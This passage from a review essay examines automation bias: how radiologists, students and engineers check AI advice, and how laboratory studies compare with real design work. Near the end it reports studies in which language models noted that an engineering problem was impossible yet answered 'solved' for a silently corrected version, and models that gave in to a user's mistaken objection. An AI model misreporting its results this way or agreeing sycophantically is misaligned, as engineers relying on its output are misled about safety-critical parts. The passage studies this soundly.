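Professional knowledge gives some protection against wrong automated advice, but even experts' accuracy falls sharply. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 physicians automated readings of heart traces. Wrong readings reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors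 training as heart specialists and from 86% to 27% among the others.

The less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk rating that was too high, but those at every experience level made similar numbers of omission errors. If engineers behave the same way, an experienced one may reject an absurd factor of safety but be no better than a junior at noticing a fault that the software does not flag.

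The knowledge also has to concern the task. Kücking and colleagues (2024) asked 210 nurses and physicians to assess wounds, and those trained in wound care followed the AI's wrong advice less often. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) looked at knowledge of AI instead, and found that people who knew a little relied on AI too much, while those who knew almost nothing tended to avoid it and those who knew a lot used it most sensibly. Long experience would therefore protect a design engineer mainly against the kinds of faults they have worked with before. A stress analyst reviewing a part for a new manufacturing process might be closer to Beck's online workers than to the senior radiologists.

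### Explanations and signs of doubt

Several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations did not help people see where the AI went wrong. Vered and colleagues (2023) concluded that explanations strengthened unwarranted trust, and Cecil and colleagues (2024) concluded that complex explanations overloaded people. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to concentrate on the highlighted areas and neglect the rest. However, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

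Information about the subject may help more than information about the AI. In Dikmen and Burns (2022), non-experts who were given relevant knowledge of the field relied less on wrong predictions. The example in the jet engine bracket study had no significant effect, but it gave participants little to test the suggestion against. An explanation that listed the loads and supports the software assumed might be more useful to an engineer, who could compare them with the brief in a minute. This would help only if the brief was correct and the engineer made the comparison.

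Software can also display a measure of confidence in its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. The model got four right and four wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had been less likely to generate. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

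The shaded words made people agree with the model more often (on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty), perhaps because they took the unshaded words to be safe. Scores for each step did not change how often people agreed, but people who saw them searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They seem to have used the scores partly as a substitute for checking. Still, they searched more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the scores may also have helped them pick some of the answers that needed checking.

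None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers kept this flaw so that the test would be realistic. The result might therefore differ for engineering software whose confidence score reliably drops when a bracket is unlike those it has learned from. Even then, engineers would have to run the full analysis when the score is low, and not skip it just because the score is high.

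### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before following a recommendation. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its mistakes came from failing to detect that ingredient in the photograph.

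Some participants immediately saw the recommendation and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. In three other designs, people had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that delayed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
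| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. But on questions the AI got wrong, people who got delayed advice still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance was not significantly different with a delay (26%) than without one (30%).

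The three delaying designs did not differ significantly. Deciding first may therefore have worked no better than waiting half a minute, although the groups were probably too small to reveal a modest difference. Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong. A firm that chose design software by asking its engineers which version they liked could end up with the one that led them to check least.

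Medical experiments in Romeo and Conti's review showed drawbacks whether doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that showing it first improved overall accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis or trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

To use this method, an engineer has to be able to reach an independent answer in a reasonable time. Choosing between two finished brackets takes a few minutes, but the Goddard experts needed two days to design one. A more practical version would be to write down the expected mass and peak stress before opening the software's result. The estimate would have to be accurate enough to reveal a serious error. If the engineer and the software both used the same wrong load, the estimate would miss the mistake.

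### People who reject good advice and people who are not misled

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers in Beck's study answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with more negative views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of its correct figures.

Scepticism helped partly because four of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptical person catches ten percentage points more of the errors but also rejects ten points more of the correct recommendations. Their accuracy would be about one point higher in that experiment, but nine points lower in an office where only five of every 100 brackets are faulty. The sceptic may still be the better checker of a safety-critical part, since missing a fault can be far worse than reanalysing a sound design, but the firm would have to do many unnecessary reanalyses.

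Some experiments found no automation bias. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified everyday objects in distorted pictures. Each person classified 192 pictures with an AI's help and 64 without it. People did better with the AI even when it was less accurate than they were.

Part of the evidence is weak because the researchers compared participants with an imaginary person who always follows the AI. Someone who follows most, but not all, of its wrong suggestions would also differ from that person. A stricter comparison with the best possible score is more convincing. That score counts a picture as correct if either the person or the AI could identify it alone. Participants came close to it, which they could hardly have done if they had often given up right answers to follow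 the AI.

Romeo and Conti cite three more experiments that found no automation bias, in which people were more likely to follow advice that fitted what they already believed. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Engineers with a similar tendency would question a strange-looking bracket and accept a familiar one with the same fault. The students who preferred conventional drones behaved somewhat like this, though nobody knows whether they were wrong.

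Results also conflict on first impressions. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. In Beck's experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Counting the studies in the review cannot settle such conflicts, because Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, left out conference papers and added some studies from their own files.

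Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that their participants did well because they were already good at recognising everyday objects, had to state their confidence in each answer and learned the correct answer after every picture. A firm could easily ask its engineers to state their confidence, but giving them prompt feedback would be much harder, because an engineer who accepts a bracket may not find out for years whether it was sound.

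## Comparisons of designers in the laboratory and at work

A laboratory result can carry over to a design office in more than one way. Suppose students accept 40% of the faulty brackets an AI recommends, but only 20% when they use a checklist. If engineers at work also accept 40% and 20%, their average behaviour is the same as the students'. If they accept 10% and 5%, the averages differ, but the checklist still helps, so the two conditions rank in the same order.

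Even then, the checklist may help students and engineers for different reasons. It might help students by telling them which faults to look for, and help engineers, who already know the faults, only by slowing them down. Replacing it with a 30-second delay would then help only the engineers. A firm needs the average to estimate how many faulty parts will get through, and the ranking to decide whether to adopt the checklist. It needs to know why the checklist works to predict what will happen when it changes the checklist.

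### Filming engineers and copying their tasks

In 2011, about a quarter of the articles in two design research journals used experiments, but few researchers had tested how well such experiments represent real design work. Cash, Hicks and Culley tested this in *A comparison of designer activity using core design situations* (2013) by filming engineers at work and then giving students similar tasks.

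The engineers worked for a company that employed seven engineers. Five volunteered, and the researchers picked three at random: one junior, one mid-level and one more senior. The researchers recorded each of them for four weeks, using cameras, screen recordings and pens that captured handwritten notes. The first three weeks were for getting used to the equipment, and the last was the study itself. The researchers took it as a good sign that the engineers checked private email and did their online banking on camera. From these recordings, the researchers chose a typical example of each of three situations: searching for information, generating ideas and reviewing a design.

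For the laboratory version, the researchers drew 12 final-year mechanical engineering students at random from a class of 40 at the University of Bath and put them in four teams of three. About 80% of the students had at least a year of industrial experience, according to an earlier paper on the same laboratory study, Cash, Hicks and Culley (2012), *A comparison of the behaviour of student engineers and professional engineers*. The students had to design a remote-controlled camera mount to hang under a helium balloon. They searched for information alone for 50 minutes, generated ideas as a team for 50 minutes, developed one idea alone for 90 minutes, and then met for 50 minutes to choose a final concept.

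Three engineers from the company also did the students' tasks, at their own desks. This helps to show whether the laboratory differs from real work because of the people or because of the task. If engineers doing the balloon task behave more like the students than like engineers doing their normal work, the task is probably the reason. But this was a single team, and it differed from the students in surroundings as well as experience.

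The researchers coded the recordings for dozens of activities, such as evaluating or sketching, and measured how long and how often people did each one. Because they had too few sessions for significance tests, they called a difference substantial if the value from real work fell outside the range of the students' values.

### Searching for information and generating ideas

The engineer at work made 72 searches and used six types of source. The students averaged 48 searches and 5.6 types of source, and the three engineers on the balloon task made between 38 and 80 searches. The differences between individuals were therefore larger than those between settings. Interpreting information took 6% of the time at work, compared with 40% for the students and 32% for the engineers on the balloon task, so the task seems to affect interpretation time more than the person does. The engineer at work also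 spent about 5% of the time asking others for information, for example through suppliers' contact forms, and could wait for the answers, whereas in the experiment any answer had to arrive within the session.

The student teams averaged 89 ideas in 50 minutes. The engineers produced 67 on the balloon task and 72 in a real session about measuring water use, so the students' average overestimates the engineers' output at work. Cash and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because the engineers produced fewer ideas than the students on both tasks.

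In the 2012 paper, Cash and colleagues compared the four student teams with two industrial teams that other researchers had recorded generating ideas for food packaging. The industrial teams produced only 60 ideas on average, but both groups slowed down by a similar amount after the first 30 minutes, the students by 28% and the industrial teams by 29%. Because the slowdown was similar even though the groups differed in size, experience, task and setting, the researchers concluded that it had the same cause in both.

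Six teams are weak evidence for that conclusion. The slowdown in individual student teams ranged from 14% to 44% in the 2013 figures, so the close match between the averages may be chance. Students might also slow down because they run out of ideas, while professionals might do so because they start discussing the ones they have.

The 2013 paper reports that idea production slowed by 43% for the engineers at work and 44% for those on the balloon task, compared with 28% for the students. But these percentages do not match the idea counts in the same table. The engineers on the balloon task had 43 ideas in the first 30 minutes and 24 in the next 20, a slowdown of 16%. The counts for the engineers at work give 15%. Unless the sessions were timed differently from the table's headings, the engineers slowed down less than the students.

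### Reviewing a design

Of the three situations, the design review most resembles checking an AI design recommendation, because people examine a proposed design and decide whether to pursue it. In the real meeting, two engineers, one of them clearly in charge, discussed test results, planned the product and decided what to prototype. In the laboratory, three students with a randomly chosen leader compared the concepts they had just developed, then drew a final concept on a single sheet of paper.

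The table shows the largest reported differences in how people spent the meetings. The activities can overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Activity | Real meeting | Student meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating (judging quality or value) | 11% | 30% on average, 13% at the lowest |
| Debating opposing views | 20% | 4% at the highest |
| Clarifying | 60% | 46% at the highest |
| Sketching | 6% | 70% on average |

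The difference in sketching probably comes from the task, because the students' brief required a drawing. Engineers on the balloon task also sketched more than those in the real meeting.

The difference in evaluating matters more for research on checking. The engineers almost stopped evaluating after the first tenth of the real meeting, whereas the students continued throughout. Cash and colleagues attribute this to the real meeting being part of a longer project, in which the engineers had several jobs to get through and were less focused on finishing one design. The engineers also spent more time than the students with formal drawings, written communications and physical components. Someone who filmed only this meeting might conclude that the engineers hardly evaluated their design, even if they had spent days testing it beforehand. In an experiment with brackets on a screen, all the checking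 happens while the researchers are watching.

Students and engineers were more alike in other activities. One of the codes, validation, meant checking whether information was authentic or valuable, which is close to checking an AI recommendation. The two groups did not differ substantially in how often they did this or in the total time they spent on it, though each instance lasted longer among the students. They also did not differ substantially in the time they spent on calculations and test results. Giving and asking for opinions took up roughly 49% of the real meeting and 45% of the students' meetings.

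The researchers' test for a substantial difference is weak, however. With only four student teams, a fifth would have the highest or lowest value on a given measure two times in five. When measured by total time, the real meeting fell outside the students' range on 16 of the 34 activities listed for the design review. Another student meeting would be expected to do so on about 14. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in sketching, but the engineers' 11% for evaluating is only just below the lowest student team's 13%.

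Cash and colleagues point out that, on most measures, the students varied so much that their range covered everything the practitioners did. A value within the students' range therefore doesn't prove similarity, because an engineer could behave quite differently from the average student and still count as matching.

For checking, this is limited evidence that some average behaviour carries over from the laboratory to work. The researchers did not plant a fault in the designs, so nobody knows whether the engineers or the students would have caught more. They did not test a checklist or any other aid in both places, so the study cannot show whether a ranking of conditions carries over. Their comparison with the balloon task gives some clues about causes, but only from one team. Both papers predate AI assistants. The people in these meetings discussed ideas that they or their colleagues had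 produced, and could ask each other why a part looked the way it did.

### When students can stand in for professionals

Software engineering researchers have long argued about using students as participants, and have run more direct tests. Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo (2015), in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, compared 17 graduate students in Madrid with 24 professionals at one company's offices in Finland and Malaysia. Both groups tried test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, and also worked in the reverse order, as the professionals usually did.

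With the usual approach, the professionals wrote longer but less complex methods (self-contained blocks of code) than the students. When both groups used test-driven development for the first time, they performed similarly. The researchers concluded that students can represent professionals when an approach is new to both.

The detailed results are less clear. Students and professionals differed on 55% of the code quality measures with the usual approach and on 49% with the new one, which is a small change. The professionals also did only one task in their usual way, while the students did four, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference.

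Still, familiarity plausibly matters. Part of a professional's advantage comes from practice with particular methods, and a new method makes some of that practice useless. This may be why two of the people who tried to design a ship's engine bracket with unfamiliar generative software did poorly despite decades in industry. But they already knew about brackets, and only the software was new to them. Students are therefore probably better substitutes for engineers learning to enter loads into a new tool than for engineers judging whether a rib is too thin. They also become worse substitutes as the engineers get used to the tool.

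Differences in skill can reverse the ranking of two conditions. In *Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals*, Falessi, Juristo and colleagues called for a closer look at the common claim that using students reduces an experiment's external validity. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) replied in *The Price of Using Students*. They agreed that journals should not reject a study just because its participants were students, but warned that skill is distributed differently among students and professionals and may change how a treatment affects people.

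To see how this could happen, suppose that an explanation beside each AI-generated bracket lowers the miss rate of less skilled checkers by 20 percentage points. It raises the miss rate of highly skilled checkers by five points, because it distracts them from their own analysis. If a share *h* of the group is highly skilled, then:

average fall in the miss rate = 20(1 − *h*) − 5*h*

In a class where 20% are highly skilled, the explanation lowers the miss rate by 15 percentage points. In an office where 90% are highly skilled, it raises the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points. The explanation has the same effect on people of equal skill in both places, but the mix of skill levels determines whether it lowers or raises the overall miss rate. Researchers can detect this if they measure each participant's skill and report the effect separately for each skill level.

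A series of experiments on storing passwords gives better evidence that a ranking can carry over from the laboratory to work. In the laboratory, none of the computer science students stored passwords securely unless explicitly asked to. Many said they would have done so for a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Password-Storage Field Study with Freelance Developers* by hiring freelancers online for a similar task. The freelancers did not store passwords securely without a prompt either.

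Both groups did better when the request mentioned security, even though the freelancers were doing a paid job. The students' explanation looks doubtful, though freelancers may not behave like a company's own staff. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) extended the comparison to company developers and concluded that participants tended to ignore security even for a web application intended for real use. These developers were writing code rather than checking it, but design reviewers could also overlook a requirement missing from the brief, such as the bolt clearance in the ship's engine task.

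### Students and professionals on the same AI task

No published study appears to have asked students and practising mechanical or structural engineers to check the same AI design recommendations, or to have run the same checking task in both a laboratory and a design office. The closest recent experiment is about software security. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals from three companies. For each of four real security flaws, participants chose between two AI-written patches (code that repairs the flaw).

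After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, then let them change their minds. The students switched 19% of the time when told that an AI had written the patch they chose, and 6% of the time when told that a human had. The professionals switched 7% of the time in both cases.

The experiment leaves open whether the label has the same effect on professionals and students, so it does not establish that professionals judge the code while students judge its author. The professionals' 7% is two switches out of 28 in each case. If they had shared the students' 19% switching rate, a group this small would still have switched no more than twice about 8% of the time.

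The participants' reasons are more informative. Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%, while professionals more often mentioned good coding practice. Everyone knew that the patches had passed the relevant tests, and Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted and concentrated on other qualities. If so, an experienced engineer might look less closely at the strength of a bracket that software has marked as compliant. Taking security for granted could do no harm in the experiment because all the patches worked, but for the same reason the experiment could not measure a miss rate.

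*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring, did measure reliance on wrong advice. It compared tutors with online workers who made the same teaching decisions with an AI's help. When suggestions had an AI label but no explanation, the tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and the online workers on about 76%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors' advantage may have come from resisting bad advice rather than from being better at the task. But they also did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasons for its suggestions. Expertise may protect people less against a persuasive explanation, although a significant difference in one condition and not in another is weak evidence of that.

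Other recent experiments on AI-written code have studied only practitioners or only students. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for longer, but their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough inspection. The researchers had planted faults in the code but deliberately did not score whether anyone found them. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students dealt with faulty AI code, including bugs that the researchers had planted. Comparing these two studies cannot show how well students represent practitioners, because the tasks and measures also differ.

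## How a laboratory task differs from the job, and how each difference affects the result

Recruiting practising engineers instead of students would remove only one of the differences between an experiment and a design office. The engineers would still face far more errors than usual, work alone without their normal software and know they were being tested. Some of these differences make people look better at checking than they are at work and others make them look worse, so an experiment could overestimate or underestimate their performance overall.

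### When errors are rare

Researchers have studied error prevalence more than any other difference between the laboratory and the job. In the jet engine bracket study, six of the 21 scored suggestions were wrong. In the emissions study, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. In a design office, one recommendation in 200 might be wrong, though a firm can't know its own rate without finding every error.

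*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment on how rarity affects detection. People with no special training looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, with no time limit on any picture. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

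When targets are rare, people seem to give up on each picture sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, wanting stronger evidence also reduces false alarms.

Wanting stronger evidence can be sensible. Suppose that a share *π* of designs is faulty. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a checker should reject a design when:

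(probability of the evidence if the design is faulty) / (probability of the evidence if it is sound) > ((1 − *π*) / *π*) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed fault)

If half of the designs are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, so slight evidence of a fault is enough to justify rejecting a design. If one design in 200 is faulty, the right-hand side rises to 199, and the checker should pass even fairly suspicious designs. But if a missed fault is 199 times as bad as a needless rejection, it falls back to 1. An engineer checking a part that could kill someone should therefore be at least as suspicious as a participant who expects half of the designs to be faulty. This calculation does not show whether people are that suspicious when almost every design they see is sound.

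Fleck and Mitroff found that many of the misses had a simpler cause, which was that people pressed the wrong key and could not correct it. They asked 20 young adults to search pictures for tools, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. People without this key missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. Many people had noticed the tool just after answering. They took under three seconds per answer on average, whereas a design reviewer takes much longer and can usually reopen the file.

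### The same cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory

The effect would hardly matter for engineers if it came only from hasty key presses, so radiologists, who take their time, provide a better test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-screening radiologists at a hospital. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of all cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

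The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Greater reluctance to report cancer in the clinic probably explains only part of the extra misses there. Under the usual statistical model of such judgements, a reader with the laboratory's error rates who became cautious enough to cut false positives to 20% would miss about 17% of the cancers, but the radiologists missed 30% in the clinic. They may also have searched less thoroughly there, but with only 50 cancers, the gap between 17% and 30% could also be due to chance.

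Evans and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of cancer in real screening, but the laboratory differed in other ways too. The radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The researchers could not have varied prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients suddenly had cancer, and nobody can read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory session. Having several differences at once matters less for predicting performance at work than for finding the cause, because the same professionals caught more cancers in the test than on the job, whatever the reason.

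Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar pattern in a 2013 experiment, in which newly trained airport screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners spotted them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. A laboratory session full of errors might leave an engineer more alert for a while afterwards.

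The medical evidence is mixed. Evans and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), in which prevalence did not affect how well readers told diseased cases from healthy ones. A later reanalysis found that prevalence did affect their confidence, which fits a change in caution.

### How far design review resembles a search for rare targets

In the closest evidence from automation, an experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people monitoring an automated system detected more of its failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand. When an experimenter makes the AI wrong 20% of the time, participants therefore probably watch it more closely than engineers watch the AI they use at work.

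A design reviewer may learn how rare errors are in a different way from a radiologist, who reads thousands of cases a year. An engineer who reviews 40 AI recommendations a year, of which one in 200 is wrong, meets a wrong one about once every five years. That engineer's expectations may come mainly from the tool's reputation or a colleague's story about a bad part.

What counts as rare is also unclear. A reviewer may find something to correct in most designs, such as a missing dimension, while a fault that would break the part hardly ever occurs. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from a mobile game about airport screening in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also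 have known the rare items less well, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Finding a small fault can make a checker miss a larger one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes how people who have found one target often overlook a second. In a related experiment, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules, and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. An engineer who has just corrected a tolerance may be less likely to notice that the design uses the wrong load.

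Searching for targets in a laboratory also takes a different kind of attention from checking a design. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for either rare or common targets, and attribute most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. An engineer's mind probably wanders less while recalculating the stress in a bracket than while scrolling through the twentieth stress plot of the afternoon. A load of 1 g instead of 10 g is also not hard to see once someone has both files open. The rarity of errors would do its harm earlier, because an engineer who seldom finds one would come to think that opening the second file is a waste of time.

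People can sometimes become too strict when faults are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the tendency to miss rare targets with the tendency to widen a category as its examples become rarer. An engineer who hardly ever sees a dangerous bracket might start to reject brackets that are only ugly. Cox examines whether feedback, which design offices give little of, determines which effect occurs.

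On balance, frequent planted errors probably make laboratory checking look better than workplace checking. They may also exaggerate how often engineers reject sound designs.

### Why experimenters plant so many errors

Experimenters use unrealistic error rates because realistic ones would need enormous experiments. To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, researchers need roughly this many wrong recommendations:

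*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *e*²

Estimating a miss rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong recommendations. Sound recommendations don't count towards the 96 because they contain no error to miss, so the total number of recommendations needed depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Total needed for 96 wrong ones | Time at ten minutes each |
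|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 192 | 32 hours |
| 1 in 5 | 480 | 80 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 1,920 | 320 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 19,200 | 3,200 hours |

A hundred participants could share 80 hours of work in single sessions of under an hour each. If there were only one error in 200 recommendations, each participant would have to work for 32 hours.

Even these totals are too low. A safety-critical firm might well want to estimate a miss rate of 5% to within two percentage points, which takes about 456 wrong recommendations, or 91,200 recommendations in all if one in 200 is wrong. The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but a careless person tends to miss several errors. If each participant judges six wrong recommendations and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the researchers need twice as many judgements (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2). Realistic studies are also slow. After nine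 months and 50 cancers, the hospital study's 30% figure still had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Researchers can get around this problem by giving many people one error each. In the first spacecraft experiment, each student saw 18 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one, an error rate of about 5%. But every student faced the same fault, so the result may reflect that fault more than checking in general. In the second experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about short sessions, but 20 correct diagnoses in an afternoon are weak evidence of how people would check after 199 over several years.

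Another way is to plant errors in real work. Many airports use software that projects pictures of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags and tells screeners how they did, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This measures people doing their actual job, but it also makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, so their performance may not match that of screeners at an airport without the software.

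### Planted errors and the errors that current models make

Even when an experiment has a realistic number of errors, they can be the wrong kind. Researchers like to plant errors with a clear right answer, such as two swapped digits or a reversed sign. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), thirteen language models checked solutions to truss problems. The researchers had corrupted some solutions by reversing a sign or swapping tension and compression. The models recognised between 90.4% and 100% of the corrupted solutions and named the first wrong step. If models can find such slips that easily, the errors that remain in AI-assisted work may be quite different.

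In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (October 2026), Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and in the other they had changed a single value or assumption to make the situation physically impossible, for example by adding a load that the beam could not carry. They did not warn the models about this, and required them to end each answer with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

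In one pair, a steel beam lay on a bed that could push up on it but not pull it down. Two heavy loads made the left end lift off by about 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also noted the inconsistency, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the lift-off and reported "solved". Sonnet 5, an older Anthropic model, treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

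Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model mentioned the flaw but solved a corrected version of the problem and gave the status "solved". Six of those 11 replies disclosed the correction in a field of the structured answer, and five only in the accompanying prose.

A person who reads the whole reply therefore gets a warning that a typical planted error lacks, while a person who sees only a green tick and a number gets no warning that the number is for a different problem from the one they posed. An experiment that presents wrong numbers without a warning could underestimate how well the first person checks, and it provides little evidence about the second. Yang and Wang did not test people, so we don't know how often engineers notice such a warning.

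The rejection of impossible problems also varies between models, runs and answer formats. GPT-6 Astra and two other models rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 5 rejected between 23 and 29 in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run about a day later. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30. The new format significantly increased rejection in three of the four models tested, but three of the four also solved fewer of the sound problems (Sonnet 5.5 went from 29 to 25). Errors copied from one version of a tool and planted in an experiment may therefore be out of date by publication, or may not match what the same model produces with a different answer format.

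These results also have limits. Eight of the 12 failures involved the beam on the bed, where it is natural to ignore a bad gauge. AI raters, supported by numerical checks, decided whether a reply had stated the flaw. The models had no tools, so an agent that can run a simulation might behave differently.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements. A design experiment that plants only wrong numbers doesn't test whether participants catch omissions, such as a missing bolt clearance or sideways load.

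### Stakes and being watched

Low stakes should make laboratory checking look worse, since a participant who accepts a weak bracket loses at most a small bonus, but there is little evidence that higher stakes help. Outside pressure had mixed effects in the earlier experiments on bonuses and accountability. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence influenced them more than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own motivation can also help, so an engineer who cares about the part may check better than a less motivated student. However, the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they had real patients, so any benefit from the higher stakes was not enough to prevent the extra misses.

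Being watched probably has the opposite effect. Participants know that someone will score their answers, and researchers often tell them that the AI can be wrong, a warning few engineers hear before each file they open. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recalls pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in a simulator. What people say or do when they are thinking about the test can differ from what they do when they are busy flying. An experiment that keeps people busy may therefore hide its purpose better than one that shows them 30 recommendations in a row. No study described here separates the effect of observation from the effects of stakes and prevalence.

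### Time, tools and colleagues

Laboratory participants usually have seconds or minutes for each decision. Stein points out that safety reviews of nuclear plants can last months and require written justifications, which force reviewers to engage with the evidence unless someone pastes in the AI's reasoning. More time should allow better checking, but reviewers on a long project may still spend little time on any one recommendation, and slowing people down is not always enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts to help people find rare targets, one of which forced them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to include short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also raised false alarms. It is therefore unknown whether shorter decision times in the laboratory make human checking look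 better or worse than it is on the job.

Laboratory participants were at a disadvantage because they had fewer tools for checking the AI's recommendations. When they compared brackets on a screen, they could not run their own stress analysis, look up the material or ask a second AI model, all of which an engineer can do at work. Judging by the work of Apostolakis and colleagues, a second model would have a good chance of catching a reversed sign in a truss calculation.

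It would help less with other faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were especially poor at detecting omissions. Models can also agree with a user's mistaken objection. When a simulated student insisted that a correct truss solution was wrong, the thirteen models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. An engineer who distrusts a sound recommendation could easily find a chatbot that agrees. Tools therefore probably make workplace checking better than laboratory studies suggest, but only if engineers use them and the tools can detect the fault.

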